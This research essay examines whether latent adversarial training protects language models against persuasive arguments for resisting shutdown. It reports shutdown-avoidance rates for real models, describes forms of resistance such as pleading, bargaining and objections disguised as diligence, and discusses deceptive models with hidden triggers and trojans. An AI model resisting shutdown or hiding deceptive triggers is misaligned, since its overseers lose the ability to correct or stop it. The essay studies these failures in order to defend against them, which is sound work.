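# Do attacks on a model's activations cover the internal states that persuasive arguments produce?

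## Latent attacks, persuasive arguments and what coverage means

Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and fine-tunes the network to keep behaving well despite the disturbance. Developers apply it to language models in the hope that a model that withstands these disturbances will also withstand inputs nobody thought to test. Persuasive arguments are such inputs, since nobody can write them all out in advance. They include arguments that a model should give up a commitment such as accepting human oversight.

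Suppose an operator writes to a model: "We are shutting you down tonight. Please finish your notes for the next system." The model agrees and writes the notes. In a new conversation, the operator puts a page of moral argument before the same two sentences, saying that patients rely on the model, that whoever can prevent harm has a duty to prevent it, and that obedience has excused many bad acts. Suppose the model now declines.

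A model can resist shutdown in several ways. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts pleading, arguing, delaying, bargaining and enlisting the user against the decision as resistance. In that paper, the good behaviour is to accept the decision and help with the handover. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a form that is harder to spot, in which the model raises objections about transition risks or sunk costs that sound like ordinary diligence but function as shutdown avoidance. There, the model should judge the decision on its merits and give no weight to its own continuity. It can still raise a sound practical objection, so anyone who trains against resistance has to decide which objections are failures.

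Wording changes what real models do when they face a shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models worked through a series of questions and learned partway that asking for the next one would run a shutdown script. Adding an instruction to comply reduced the rate of shutdown avoidance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. The instruction was an order with no moral argument, so the experiment is relevant to shutdown but hardly at all to persuasion.

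### From words to activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In Llama-2-7B, an open model that recurs in this research, the vector has 4,096 coordinates and passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so each token position carries a running sum called the residual stream. This idea is central to the account of these models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *Talking Heads*, an analysis of two language models, found that the models write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, and later layers read them from there. A few directions out of 4,096 can therefore strongly affect what the model does next.

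Each layer also contains attention, an operation that carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The word "tonight" in the operator's message starts with the same vector with or without the page of argument. After the first layer the two versions can differ, because attention can bring in material from the argument, and in later layers the vector at "tonight" may contain information about patients and duties. The argument can affect the answer only through the activations, so it is tempting to disturb them directly and skip the search for arguments.

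### One step of latent adversarial training

The name dates from work on image classifiers by Singh, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*. For language models the usual starting point is Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, whose objective is

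$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here xᵢ is a training prompt and yᵢ is the good answer to it. The function f is the model from its input up to a chosen layer, g is the rest of the model, and θ stands for the weights of both. The loss L is large when the model gives the good answer a low probability. The latent attack δᵢ is a change to the activations, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size the change may have. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging change within the budget, and the outer minimum is over the weights, so training looks for weights that keep this loss low.

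In the shutdown case, x is the operator's two sentences and y is the reply that agrees and writes the notes. In each training step, the program first runs the model on x up to a chosen layer, which Casper and colleagues set at layer 4 of 32 for Llama-2-7B. It adds a small δ to the activations there, runs the remaining layers and computes the loss. With the weights frozen, it computes how the loss changes with each coordinate of δ and moves δ slightly in the direction that increases the loss. If δ is now longer than ε, the program shrinks it back to length ε. It repeats this process, known as projected gradient descent, for several rounds. The program then holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights to make the good answer more likely despite δ. Finally, it discards δ and moves on to the next batch.

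Two 2026 papers use few steps in each round of latent adversarial training (LAT). *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, which uses LAT to suppress leaks of information, attacks four layers spread over the depth of the network. Each round takes 8 search steps within a radius of 2.0, then updates the model twice. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, by Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, uses LAT against harmful requests, with 16 search steps within a radius of 6.0 followed by 4 weight updates.

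Casper and colleagues use latent attacks during training, aiming to make models more robust to prompts that developers did not foresee. Their threat model explicitly excludes users changing a deployed model's activations.

### Attacks with and without a named output

The objective above describes an untargeted attack. The search raises the loss on the good answer, and any other output counts as success, including a refusal, a change of subject or nonsense. In the shutdown case, an untargeted attack might cut the probability of "Yes, I'll finish the notes" from 95% to 5% without making the model more likely to resist the shutdown.

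A targeted attack raises the probability of a particular bad output. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give each training prompt x both a harmless answer c and a harmful answer r. Their search looks for the δ that minimises

$$-\log P\big(r \mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big)\;-\;\log\big(1-P(c \mid g(f(x)+\delta))\big)$$

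The first term shrinks as the harmful answer becomes more likely, and the second as the harmless answer becomes less likely. The weight update uses the same formula with c and r swapped and δ left in place. Training also includes a loss on ordinary requests, computed without an attack, to keep the model useful.

Their jailbreak experiments train on harmful requests rather than dispositions. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) comes closer to targeting a disposition, because its search pushes the model toward agreeing with undesirable statements from a personality inventory. For shutdown, someone would have to write the bad answer r. If every r is a plea for the model's life, the training objective does not direct the search toward states that lead to sober talk of transition risks. Both kinds of answer may depend on mostly the same mechanisms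 inside the model, but the objective does not ensure this.

### Why text does not allow the same search

Developers would rather search for the worst argument itself, but they cannot use gradients to do so. A gradient describes the effect of changing a number slightly, and tokens cannot change slightly because no word lies a thousandth of the way from "duty" to "harm". As Casper and colleagues put it, "tokenization is not differentiable". A program can move the vector for "duty" along the gradient, but the resulting vector will almost never match a token in the vocabulary. Trying every text is also infeasible, since Llama-2's 32,000 tokens can form about 10⁴⁵⁰ texts of 100 tokens.

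Some methods use gradients for part of a search over text. Greedy coordinate gradient, for instance, uses them to shortlist token swaps in a suffix to the prompt, then runs the model on the shortlist and keeps the best candidate. Sheshadri and colleagues compared their recipe with R2D2, a defence that trains against suffixes from this kind of search. By their count, R2D2 needed 6,558 times the compute of plain refusal training, while their recipe with LAT needed 9 times. The suffixes also tend to be unreadable strings, so even with that much compute the search does not find a moral argument.

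### Displacement

To compare an argument with a latent attack, one has to express the argument's work in the same currency, as a change to activations. Write f(x) for the activations at a chosen layer on the tokens of the plain request, and f(x | a) for the activations at that layer on the same tokens when the argument a comes first. The displacement is

$$d = f(x \mid a) - f(x)$$

with one vector for each token of the request. At "tonight", it is the vector from the run with the argument minus the vector from the run without it.

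Assogba and colleagues compute something close to this for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request. They compare the activations on the request's tokens when the request appears alone and when it appears inside a jailbreak template. They first re-express the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each vector by a few active features out of 65,000 or more, and average over the request's tokens. An average can hide a large change at one token, and a distance between features is not a distance in the residual stream, so their figures are not directly comparable with ε.

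Their procedure also works only if the request appears word for word inside the longer prompt. This excludes the persuasive prompts in their test set, which reword the harmful request, for example as a logical appeal or with an expert's endorsement, so the original tokens are no longer there to compare. In the shutdown case, the argument comes before the operator's two sentences and leaves them unchanged, so the subtraction works. If the argument had come after them, the displacement would have been zero, because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it.

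Even when the argument comes before the request, displacement omits the activations of the argument's own several hundred tokens, which remain available to attention in every later layer. The extreme case is the embedding layer, where a model like Llama has only looked up each token's vector. The request's tokens have the same vectors there with and without the argument, so d is zero, even though the argument's whole effect occurs in later layers. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the token positions of the training prompt, so their attacks have no positions that correspond to an argument's extra tokens.

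### Three senses of coverage

The claim that latent attacks cover persuasive arguments can mean different things. *State coverage* means the displacement d that an argument causes in the activations at the attacked layer is within the perturbation budget ε, or ‖d‖ ≤ ε. Anyone with access to the model can check this with two forward passes.

*Effect coverage* means that some latent attack within the budget changes the model's later computation in the same way as the argument does, even if the displacement d is far longer than the budget. Suppose d has length 30 at the last token of the request, but only its component along one direction, of length 5, affects how the later layers compute the answer. The rest of d encodes topic and tone. A latent attack of length 5 along that direction then has the same effect as the argument. A budget of 6 therefore covers the effect but not the state, since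 d is five times the budget.

*Training coverage* means that a model trained against latent attacks also resists a persuasive argument, whether or not the attacks and the argument produce matching internal states. Researchers can test for it by giving the trained model the argument and checking its answer.

State coverage yields resistance to an argument if the trained model behaves well at every point in the ball of radius ε around f(x), which is a strong premise. If f(x) + d lies in that ball, the model behaves well there and the argument fails. This also assumes that the activations of the request's tokens already contain everything the later layers use from the argument. If those layers attend to the argument's own tokens, f(x) + d no longer describes the whole state of the model. In a 32-layer model, this can happen in 28 layers after an attack at layer 4, but in only two after an attack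 at layer 30, the last of the four layers that Sheshadri and colleagues use against jailbreaks. Finally, d must be the displacement that the argument produces in the trained model, because training changes f as well as g.

Effect coverage also supports the same conclusion. If some δ in the ball changes the later computation in the same way as the argument, and the model answers well under δ, it answers well under the argument. The argument's extra tokens need not be negligible here, since δ may stand in for whatever the later layers would have taken from them. But effect coverage is much harder to verify, because two changes may produce the same answer through different computations, and a δ that matches an argument's effect on one request may not match it on the next.

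Resistance in a test does not show that the latent attacks reached the argument's internal states. A model may resist an argument whose state lies far outside the ball, perhaps because training weakened some mechanism that the argument depended on. It may also resist because it has become rigid. For example, a model that answers every message by agreeing to shut down resists every argument, but it is useless. Because a model can resist in these ways, a displacement well beyond ε does not show that the argument will succeed.

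### Two gaps in practice

Training does not guarantee the premise that the model behaves well throughout the ball. A model can withstand every latent attack used in training and still behave badly at some point within the ball. The search for δ is local. It starts at one point, follows the gradient for 8 or 16 steps and stops, which leaves many directions untried in a space with 4,096 coordinates per token. The weight update then trains the model to behave well under the δ that the search found, which may be much milder than the worst one in the ball. That δ may even lie well inside the boundary, since ε only sets its maximum size.

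The other gap arises because each ball surrounds the activations of a training prompt. For their jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues built the training prompts from harmful requests, filtered for length and diversity. Such prompts do not include a polite notice of shutdown. If someone added one, a differently worded notice such as "we are retiring you this evening" would still have its own activations, with no ball around them unless that sentence was added too. Researchers expect some of the robustness to spread to other prompts, reasoning that activations represent concepts more abstractly than text does. The inequality ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is not evidence for or against that expectation.

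### What a norm allows

A budget of 6 sounds small or large depending on what one pictures. The L2 norm, which most of this work uses, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If every one of 4,096 coordinates changes by 0.1, the norm is

$$\sqrt{4096 \times 0.1^2} = 64 \times 0.1 = 6.4$$

If one coordinate changes by 6.4 and the others stay the same, the norm is again 6.4. The radius of 6.0 that Assogba and colleagues use narrowly excludes both changes, but scaling them down by 7% would bring them within it. A radius of 2.0 allows a change of about 0.03 in every coordinate, or of 2.0 in a single coordinate.

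Direction makes an equally large difference. In 4,096 dimensions, a change of length 6.4 in a random direction typically has a component of only about 0.1 along any direction chosen beforehand. An optimised search can put the full 6.4 along that direction, 64 times as much. Because changes of equal length can have such different effects, Casper and colleagues compared LAT with training on random perturbations of the same norm. An argument's displacement presumably falls somewhere between the random change and the optimised one, but we can't tell where from its length alone.

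A plain ball also doesn't fit the shape of real activations. Sheshadri and colleagues call it "arguably unnatural" because activations vary more along some directions than others. A shift of 6.4 would be unremarkable along a direction in which everyday prompts differ by 20, but along one in which they differ by 0.5, it would be far outside anything ordinary text produces. Casper and colleagues tried budgets scaled to the spread of each coordinate and saw no clear difference in their results. They also clip the perturbed activations to the range that occurs in the current batch. This can reduce a shift of 6.4 in a single coordinate, but it rarely affects a shift of 0.1 in every coordinate.

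The size of a change in activations also depends on whether the norm is taken per token or over the whole prompt. If each of 25 tokens moves by 6.4, the norm over the whole prompt is 32, so a budget of 10 per token would include this change and a budget of 10 for the entire prompt would exclude it. A published ε does not always come with a note of which norm it limits. Activation norms also differ between layers, and when Casper and colleagues compared layers, they set the budget as a fixed proportion of the activation norm to keep the comparison fair. They concede that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret and hard to choose on principle. A displacement can therefore be compared with an ε only if both refer to the same layer and count tokens in the same way.

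## Three views of what latent attacks cover

Suppose someone makes that comparison properly and finds that an argument's displacement is five times ε. Researchers have given more than one reason to expect latent attacks to help, and how bad that result would be depends on the reason.

On the most hopeful view, latent attacks cover more than any search over text could, because they can trigger a failure without finding the words that would cause it. Critics raise two objections. The first is that a real input, perhaps a long argument, can put a model in a natural internal state that is too far away for a small attack to reach. The second is that many of the attacked states correspond to no text, so making the model robust to them is wasted effort. Both can be true, because the region a small attack can reach may contain many states that no prompt produces and still exclude the state that a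 particular argument produces.

These views come from work on problems other than persuasion. The early proposals concern models that deceive their trainers, and the later work concerns hidden triggers and harmful requests. None of this work tests an argument against accepting oversight, so we can only infer how it applies to such arguments.

### Describing an input without writing it

Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs on which a model misbehaves and trains the model to behave well on them. One might think it enough to watch the model for a long time instead. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, explains why it isn't. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably in n independent trials and will face m more. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in the new trials is

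$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After a million clean trials, the risk over the next million is about 50%. Ten million clean trials would lower it to 9%. The formula also assumes that deployment looks exactly like training, an assumption that fails for a model that misbehaves only under some special condition.

Searching for the special condition can fail because nobody can construct certain inputs. Hubinger gives an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody had found when Hubinger wrote. A deceptive model could behave well until those primes appear in its input. The model could check them with one multiplication, but anyone who wanted to provoke the failure during training would have to factor the number first.

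Christiano's answer was to relax the adversary's task by letting it describe an input instead of writing one, for instance as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. A stronger overseer then judges whether the model would misbehave on inputs that fit the description. Christiano sets two conditions for this to work. The adversary must be able to easily find a pseudo-input on which the model fails, if one exists. It must also remain "easy enough" for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input.

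The conditions pull against each other, because every description that one allows helps the adversary and burdens the model. At the extreme, the adversary could describe "inputs that make the model want to kill everyone", which assumes the failure instead of finding it. No model can pass that test. Christiano would exclude such descriptions by rule. Hubinger instead weights each description by how likely a real input is to fit it. If α is the description that the adversary picks and x is an input from deployment, the penalty on the model is

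$$P(\alpha(x))\cdot P(\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid \alpha(x))$$

Suppose one message in 10,000 contains a moral argument against shutdown, and the model resists after a fifth of these. The penalty is 0.0001 × 0.2, or 0.00002. A description that fits one message in a billion adds at most a billionth to the penalty, even if the model misbehaves every time.

Hubinger's notion of acceptable behaviour is close to the commitment in the shutdown case. It may include corrigibility, roughly a readiness to let humans correct or stop the system, but honest mistakes and useless replies still count as acceptable. A model may therefore write bad handover notes but not argue its way out of the handover. Untargeted latent attacks don't preserve this distinction, because bad notes also count as a success for the attacker. Targeted attacks can preserve it if someone chooses the bad answers carefully.

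One of Hubinger's hard cases is closer still to persuasion. A model may be free of deception only because it has not thought for long enough or does not know enough about its situation, and more thought or knowledge may make it deceptive. Hubinger adds that other AI systems might seek out situations that cause this change. An argument against oversight could work this way, by giving the model a line of thought it had not yet reached. The overseer could then infer very little from the model's earlier good behaviour.

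### The Agent and the Surgeon

Relaxed adversarial training needs a practical way to produce pseudo-inputs. Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed using changes to activations. In this early form of LAT, a Surgeon searches for latent attacks on an Agent, the model in training, using full information about what the Agent was about to do. A latent attack serves as a pseudo-input because it stands for any input that would leave the Agent in the same state, and nobody has to know what that input is.

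The RSA case shows why this might help. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors must have something inside it that detects them and changes its behaviour. Jermyn pictures this as a switch, which the Surgeon can flip even though it cannot find the factors. If training makes the Agent behave well with the switch flipped, the Agent should also behave well when the real factors appear. In the shutdown case, the Surgeon would only need to activate whatever inside the model makes a shutdown look like a harm to prevent, without writing a page about patients and duties. Jermyn compares the Surgeon's changes to intrusive thoughts, and he wants the Agent to develop safeguards against acting on them.

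The least secure step is generalizing from the flipped switch to a real input. A change to the activations flips the switch and leaves the rest of the network as it was, whereas a real input also changes much else. The Agent might therefore learn to react to signs of tampering and ignore the bad thought itself. That safeguard would do nothing against an argument, because an argument involves no tampering.

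Jermyn worried more that the Surgeon would win too easily. If the goal is a model that never writes the word "kill", a Surgeon with access to the final layer can force the Agent to write it, and the Agent learns nothing useful. He therefore suggested keeping the Surgeon out of the last few layers, letting it change no more than perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. If the Surgeon still wins every time, the limits are too loose. Developers could start with tight limits and relax them as the Agent improves. Jermyn also wanted the Surgeon to be a simple program, because a complicated one might have its own goals and train the Agent to serve them.

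Later experiments on language models drew the limits differently. In a layer of 4,096 activations, 10% is about 410, and if each of these changes by 5, the L2 norm of the whole change is

$$5\times\sqrt{410}\approx 101$$

Assogba and colleagues allow 6.0. Jermyn meant the 5 as an illustration, and activation scale varies between models, so the ratio is not a precise comparison. Still, an L2 budget does not require most activations to stay untouched, as Jermyn did. Sheshadri and colleagues also attack layer 30 of 32, which is well inside the region Jermyn wanted to exclude.

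One reader of the post thought that selectively changing an inner state would be no easier than searching for a bad input. Another asked whether training might hide the switch instead of disabling it. If the Agent's workings become too tangled for the Surgeon to interpret, the Surgeon finds nothing and the loss looks just as good. Jermyn agreed that the training pushes in this direction and hoped that real robustness would be easier to reach than concealment. He also thought that LAT had to start early, since it could not repair a model that was already robustly deceptive. This restriction matters less for persuasion, because a model that sincerely accepts oversight until someone talks it out of doing so is not deceptive beforehand.

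### Two justifications in one footnote

Casper and colleagues kept Jermyn's central hope that developers could remove failures without finding the inputs that cause them. They also list persuasive text as a form of jailbreak. In a talk, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper describes a gap between the failures that developers identify and the ones they miss. He wants to shrink this gap and get some idea of its size.

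Casper and colleagues, who published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, have given two different explanations of how latent attacks address this gap. In a footnote to an early version, they write that the mappings from layer to layer are not usually surjective, meaning that some possible outputs don't come from any input, so "not all latent states are inducible by real inputs". They say this relaxation of the problem gives LAT the potential to make up for failures that developers have not identified.

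The footnote in the sixth version also states that "multiple inputs may map to similar latent states", so the neighbourhood of one latent state "may correspond to distant or unknown inputs".

According to the early explanation, the ball around the activations for the operator's two-sentence notice is useful because it contains states that no text produces. Training on those states can protect the model only indirectly, by repairing some mechanism that real inputs also use. The later explanation is that the ball also contains states that other texts produce, including texts that look nothing like the notice. One of these texts might be the notice with a moral argument in front of it. Training then protects the model directly, because the model has been trained on the state that the argument will produce, or on one very close to it.

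Both explanations can be true of the same ball, but different evidence would count against each. The later explanation requires state coverage, so it fails for an argument whose displacement has length 30 if ε is 6. That measurement would not count against the early explanation, which doesn't require the ball to contain the argument's state. The early explanation would be weakened if models trained against latent attacks were no more robust to unfamiliar text than other models. Anyone who cites the paper in support of coverage therefore needs to specify which explanation they are relying on.

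Casper and colleagues also describe latent attacks as a relaxation of attacks on inputs and suggest that LAT could support stronger assurances of robustness. Some mathematics shows what such an assurance would require. Let X be the set of all prompts and S the set of states in which the model has learned to behave well. If S contains every state that a prompt can produce, then

$$\max_{x\in X} L(g(f(x)))\;\le\;\max_{s\in S} L(g(s))$$

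and good behaviour throughout S guarantees good behaviour on every prompt. A ball around the activations of a few thousand training prompts does not obviously contain every such state. For images, where the rival attack is itself a small change to the pixels, a large enough latent ball can contain everything that such a change produces. Adding a page of argument is not a small change to a two-sentence prompt, and if the resulting state lies outside S, the inequality has nothing to say about it.

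The choice of layer further complicates the later explanation. Casper and colleagues argue that representations become more compressed and abstract as they pass through the network, so distant inputs might end up close together. In image classifiers, they attack a layer near the end, where we would expect this compression to have happened. In language models, they found that relatively early layers worked best, such as layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier. After so few layers, a notice and a reworded version of it may still have quite different representations. The success of early layers fits better with the idea that latent attacks expose faulty mechanisms in later layers.

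The paper's experiments with trojans come close to testing Jermyn's switch. A trojan is a hidden trigger planted in a model during training. Casper and colleagues planted eight in Llama-2-7B-chat, each of which made the model answer a keyword with a nonsensical string. They then trained the model on 10,000 desirable examples without triggers, while applying latent attacks, attacks on the input embeddings or random latent changes. Latent attacks removed the trojans better than embedding attacks did with one dataset of conversations but worse with another, although the trojans were the same. In some configurations, every method left the trojans more firmly in place than before, so latent attacks evidently do not find every switch.

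Their image experiments tested two kinds of trigger, artificial patches pasted onto pictures and natural features that some pictures already had. Measured by the area under the curve of clean-image accuracy against robustness, latent attacks improved on ordinary adversarial training by 68% for the patches but only 1.5% for the natural features. A persuasive argument consists of ordinary words and ideas, so it resembles a natural feature more than a patch. Applying a result about image classifiers to persuasive arguments is a large extrapolation, but the result gives some reason to doubt that success against artificial triggers carries over to natural ones.

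### A switch too large for the budget

A commenter on Jermyn's post pointed out that limiting the size of each change could prevent the Surgeon from triggering the misbehavior. Suppose one activation stays near 0 on ordinary inputs and rises to 50 when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048, and later layers misbehave only when it is close to 50. If the Surgeon can change an activation by at most 5, it can raise this one only to about 5, which is too low to trigger the misbehavior.

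The Surgeon can try the activations that feed the switch instead. If 100 of them feed it, each with a weight of 0.1, then raising each by 5 adds

$$100\times 0.1\times 5=50$$

and the switch flips. In a layer of 1,000 activations, the 10% rule allows exactly this many changes. A switch is therefore not safe from the Surgeon merely because it takes large values.

The objection is stronger when earlier layers perform a check that small changes cannot satisfy. Suppose they multiply two candidate factors and pass on a signal only if all 2,048 binary digits of the product are right. Getting 2,047 digits right has the same effect on the switch as getting none right, and the gradient is zero, so a gradient search has no direction to follow. The commenter points out that the Surgeon might have to reproduce the activations that encode a genuine factorisation, which could be as hard as factoring the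 number. Another reader had raised a related worry that a model might become deceptive abruptly, without passing through a stage where small changes to its activations would reveal anything. Jermyn acknowledged that he was assuming this would not happen.

The commenter proposed giving the Surgeon a total budget, which it could use for a few large changes or many small ones. Under the previous limits, 100 changes of 5 add up to 500. With a total budget of 500, the Surgeon could put 50 on the switch and have 450 left. The commenter also suggested measuring the budget by the L2 norm. A hundred changes of 5 have an L2 norm of √(100 × 5²) = 50, so a budget that allows them also allows a single change of 50. Changes to later layers could use up more of the budget, since they affect the output more directly.

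Jermyn liked the total budget and suggested that the Surgeon should weigh the size of its edits against the damage they do. He also wanted to base the maximum size on the Agent's own weights. If inputs and weights are around 1, a network with N neurons in each of d layers cannot produce activations much larger than Nᵈ, because each layer multiplies its input by at most N. For four layers of 100 neurons, this limit is 100 million, which is high enough to allow a switch at 50 but rules out almost nothing. Jermyn's tighter bound is the product of the layers' largest eigenvalues. A layer's largest eigenvalue roughly measures how much the layer can stretch its input. If it is 2 in each of four layers, an input of size 3 can grow to about 48.

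Most latent training on language models now uses an L2 budget, so in one respect it has adopted the remedy. But with a budget of 6.0, the attack can still raise the switch by only 6, and the switch must reach 50. Clipping to the batch's range, which Casper and colleagues use to keep attacks out of irrelevant regions, limits the attack further. If no activation in a batch of short shutdown notices exceeds 20, the attack cannot raise the switch to 50 whatever the budget. Clipping then excludes a natural state because it happens not to occur in the batch.

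The comment is about a cryptographic trigger, and applying it to persuasion requires further assumptions. Suppose that something inside the model adds up reasons for making an exception to its commitment. Each good reason adds 2.5, and the model makes the exception when the total reaches 50. An attack with a budget of 5 can then imitate the effect of only two reasons, but a page of argument may contain twenty. The page is ordinary text, so the model can reach the total of 50 just by reading it. A model that has learned to withstand the attack may therefore still make the exception after reading the full page.

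The search may also never reach the switch, even with a larger budget, because an untargeted attack follows whatever raises the loss fastest. If a change of length 2 is enough to make the model write nonsense, the search will tend to find that first, and training will repair it. The search then moves on to the next weakness that a small change can exploit. A developer could see the loss under attack fall for weeks while the mechanism that responds to arguments stayed unchanged.

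But persuasion may be an easier case than RSA-2048. Christiano chose RSA-2048 because its factors are nearly impossible to find, whereas people write persuasive arguments every day. Ordinary text also expresses ideas such as harm and duty with varying strength, so a model probably represents them in a graded way that an attack can adjust.

An attack also doesn't have to flip the switch if it can imitate the switch's effects. Suppose the switch is in layer 10, and by layer 16 the only trace of it that matters to the answer is a shift of length 5 along one direction. An attack at layer 16 with a budget of 5 can add that shift directly, which would be effect coverage. This is harder for an attack at layer 4, because its change must still have the right effect after twelve more layers of computation. The objection from large switches is therefore strongest against attacks with small budgets at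 early layers, the kind Casper and colleagues use on language models.

### Training on states that no prompt produces

If the budget is raised until the attack can flip any switch, Jermyn's original problem returns, because the attack can then also wreck the model in ways that no input could. *Enhancing safety alignment in LLMs via realistic latent adversarial training*, a University of Oxford project description for master's students, starts from this problem. The project is about harmful requests and the jailbreaks that get models to answer them.

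According to the description, existing methods do not check whether a valid prompt could produce the states they attack, so training probably includes states that never occur in practice. The description calls this a waste of model capacity, because the model loses some general ability while learning to behave safely under unrealistic attacks. It also notes that this kind of safety training often makes models refuse too much.

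It then argues that this waste leads current methods to miss distant states. To limit the damage, they search only close to prompts that people have already identified as harmful, which excludes states that new kinds of attack would produce. If developers could confine the search to reachable states, they could extend it further from those prompts. In the shutdown case, a search with a radius of 30 might then include the argument that a search with a radius of 6 misses, without training the model on the vast number of unreachable states in the larger ball.

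This is a project proposal and reports no results. It does not estimate how many attacked states are unreachable or how much they reduce general ability. Its proposed methods would encourage or enforce reachability during the search, but it does not explain how they would establish that a state is reachable. The obvious way is to search for a prompt that produces the state, but attacking activations was meant to avoid searching over prompts.

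The University of Oxford proposal and the early footnote by Casper and colleagues both say that some latent states have no corresponding input. Casper and colleagues saw these states as the source of LAT's potential, while the proposal treats them as a source of waste. Whether training on such a state helps depends on what the model learns from it. Suppose an attack strongly activates a feature for "this would cause harm" but none of the features that normally accompany it, such as those for a victim, a cause or a setting. No text produces this combination. Training might still teach the later layers not to treat the harm feature as a reason to resist a shutdown, which would then apply when a real argument activates the same feature. This is how Jermyn's intrusive thoughts are supposed to help. But the model might instead learn a separate response to harm without a victim, which would be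 useless against any argument that mentions a victim.

Hubinger's penalty would give such a state no weight, because a description that no deployment input fits has a probability of zero. The LAT objective contains no such probability, so it gives full weight to the most damaging change in the ball, however often prompts would cause it, if they ever could. Restricting attacks to reachable states would restore a crude version of Hubinger's weighting, with equal weight for every reachable state and none for the rest. A state produced by a common argument would still get the same weight as one produced by a bizarre string of symbols, so a developer who cared mainly about persuasion would want to weight the attacks by how likely people are to write text that produces those states.

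### What would tell the views apart

The most basic disagreement is about whether prompts can produce the states that attacks reach. There is a proof that activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations, leads to states that no prompt produces exactly. The proof alone doesn't support the complaint about waste, because a prompt might produce a slightly different state with the same effect on the answer, which would make training on the attacked state worthwhile.

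Researchers would also need to know how far persuasive arguments move the activations and in which directions. A displacement shorter than ε would be good evidence for Casper and colleagues' later explanation. A much longer one would support the commenter's objection, unless only a short component of it changed the answer. Researchers would have to isolate that component, for example by removing one direction at a time from the displacement and checking whether the model still changes its answer.

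Training against an attack on a short prompt, even one in the right direction, may do little to prepare the model for a long conversation. Suppose training makes the model keep its commitment when its activations move along the direction for "this would cause harm". After forty messages of debate, the model may represent the same idea along a somewhat different direction, or the old direction may have come to mean something else. The safeguard would then respond to the wrong thing. Jermyn's proposal avoids this problem because his switch has a fixed place in the network, but the problem does affect approaches that rely on concepts having stable directions.

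Researchers could avoid some of these questions by testing transfer directly. They could train one copy of a model with latent attacks and another on the same examples without them, then give both the same arguments against accepting a shutdown. If the first copy resisted more of the arguments and still answered ordinary requests sensibly, that would establish training coverage for those arguments, whatever displacements they produced. The early explanation by Casper and colleagues predicts such a result. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the attacks might have been too small, at the wrong layer or aimed at the wrong bad answers.

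Training against even perfectly realistic attacks can make a model worse at other things, so a drop in general ability after LAT would not show that unreachable states caused it. If the claim about waste is right, a model trained only on reachable states should keep more of its ability at the same level of robustness. Making that comparison requires a way to tell, at least approximately, which states are reachable.

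## Whether any prompt can produce a perturbed state

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that activation steering almost surely leads to states that no prompt produces. "Non-surjective" means that the map from prompts to states does not reach every state.

Mishra and colleagues first argue that a model can receive only finitely many prompts, because its vocabulary and context window are finite. Each prompt produces one state at a given layer and token. The reachable states are therefore separate points in a space with thousands of continuous coordinates. Mishra and colleagues call the regions between these points holes.

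The proof covers prompts of every kind, including moral arguments about shutdown. The experiments in the same paper cover only harmful requests and role-play.

### Why two prompts almost never share a state

The proof builds on work by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, who show that different prompts almost surely give different states at the last token. Take two prompts s and s′, write r(s; θ) for the last-token state that s produces in a model with weights θ, and define

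$$h(\theta)=\|r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\|^2$$

The prompts collide when h is zero. Because a transformer consists of smooth operations, h is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.

Nikolaou and colleagues can rule out the first possibility with a single setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states. If the prompts' last tokens differ, the researchers switch off the rest of the network, so that the state is the last token's vector plus its position vector. If the prompts differ only earlier, they set one attention head to copy information from the first mismatch to the last token. Random initial weights therefore cause a collision with probability zero. A step of gradient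 descent can stretch and bend the space of weights but almost never flattens a region of it, so the result still holds after any finite number of training steps.

"Almost surely" refers to the random draw of the initial weights. The proof also assumes smooth activation functions and full-precision arithmetic. It doesn't cover quantized models, which store each weight in a few bits, though Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in those either.

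They also compared 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code, which makes about 5 billion pairs, and again found no collisions. But some states were close together. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two last-token states was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. A latent attack with a budget of 2.0 or 6.0 could easily cross such gaps if activations in the attacked models have a similar scale. The theorem is therefore compatible with the later footnote in which Casper and colleagues claim only that several inputs may have *similar* states. But these distances describe only the closest pair among billions, so they don't show whether a plain shutdown notice and the same notice after a page of argument produce states this close.

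### What each theorem covers

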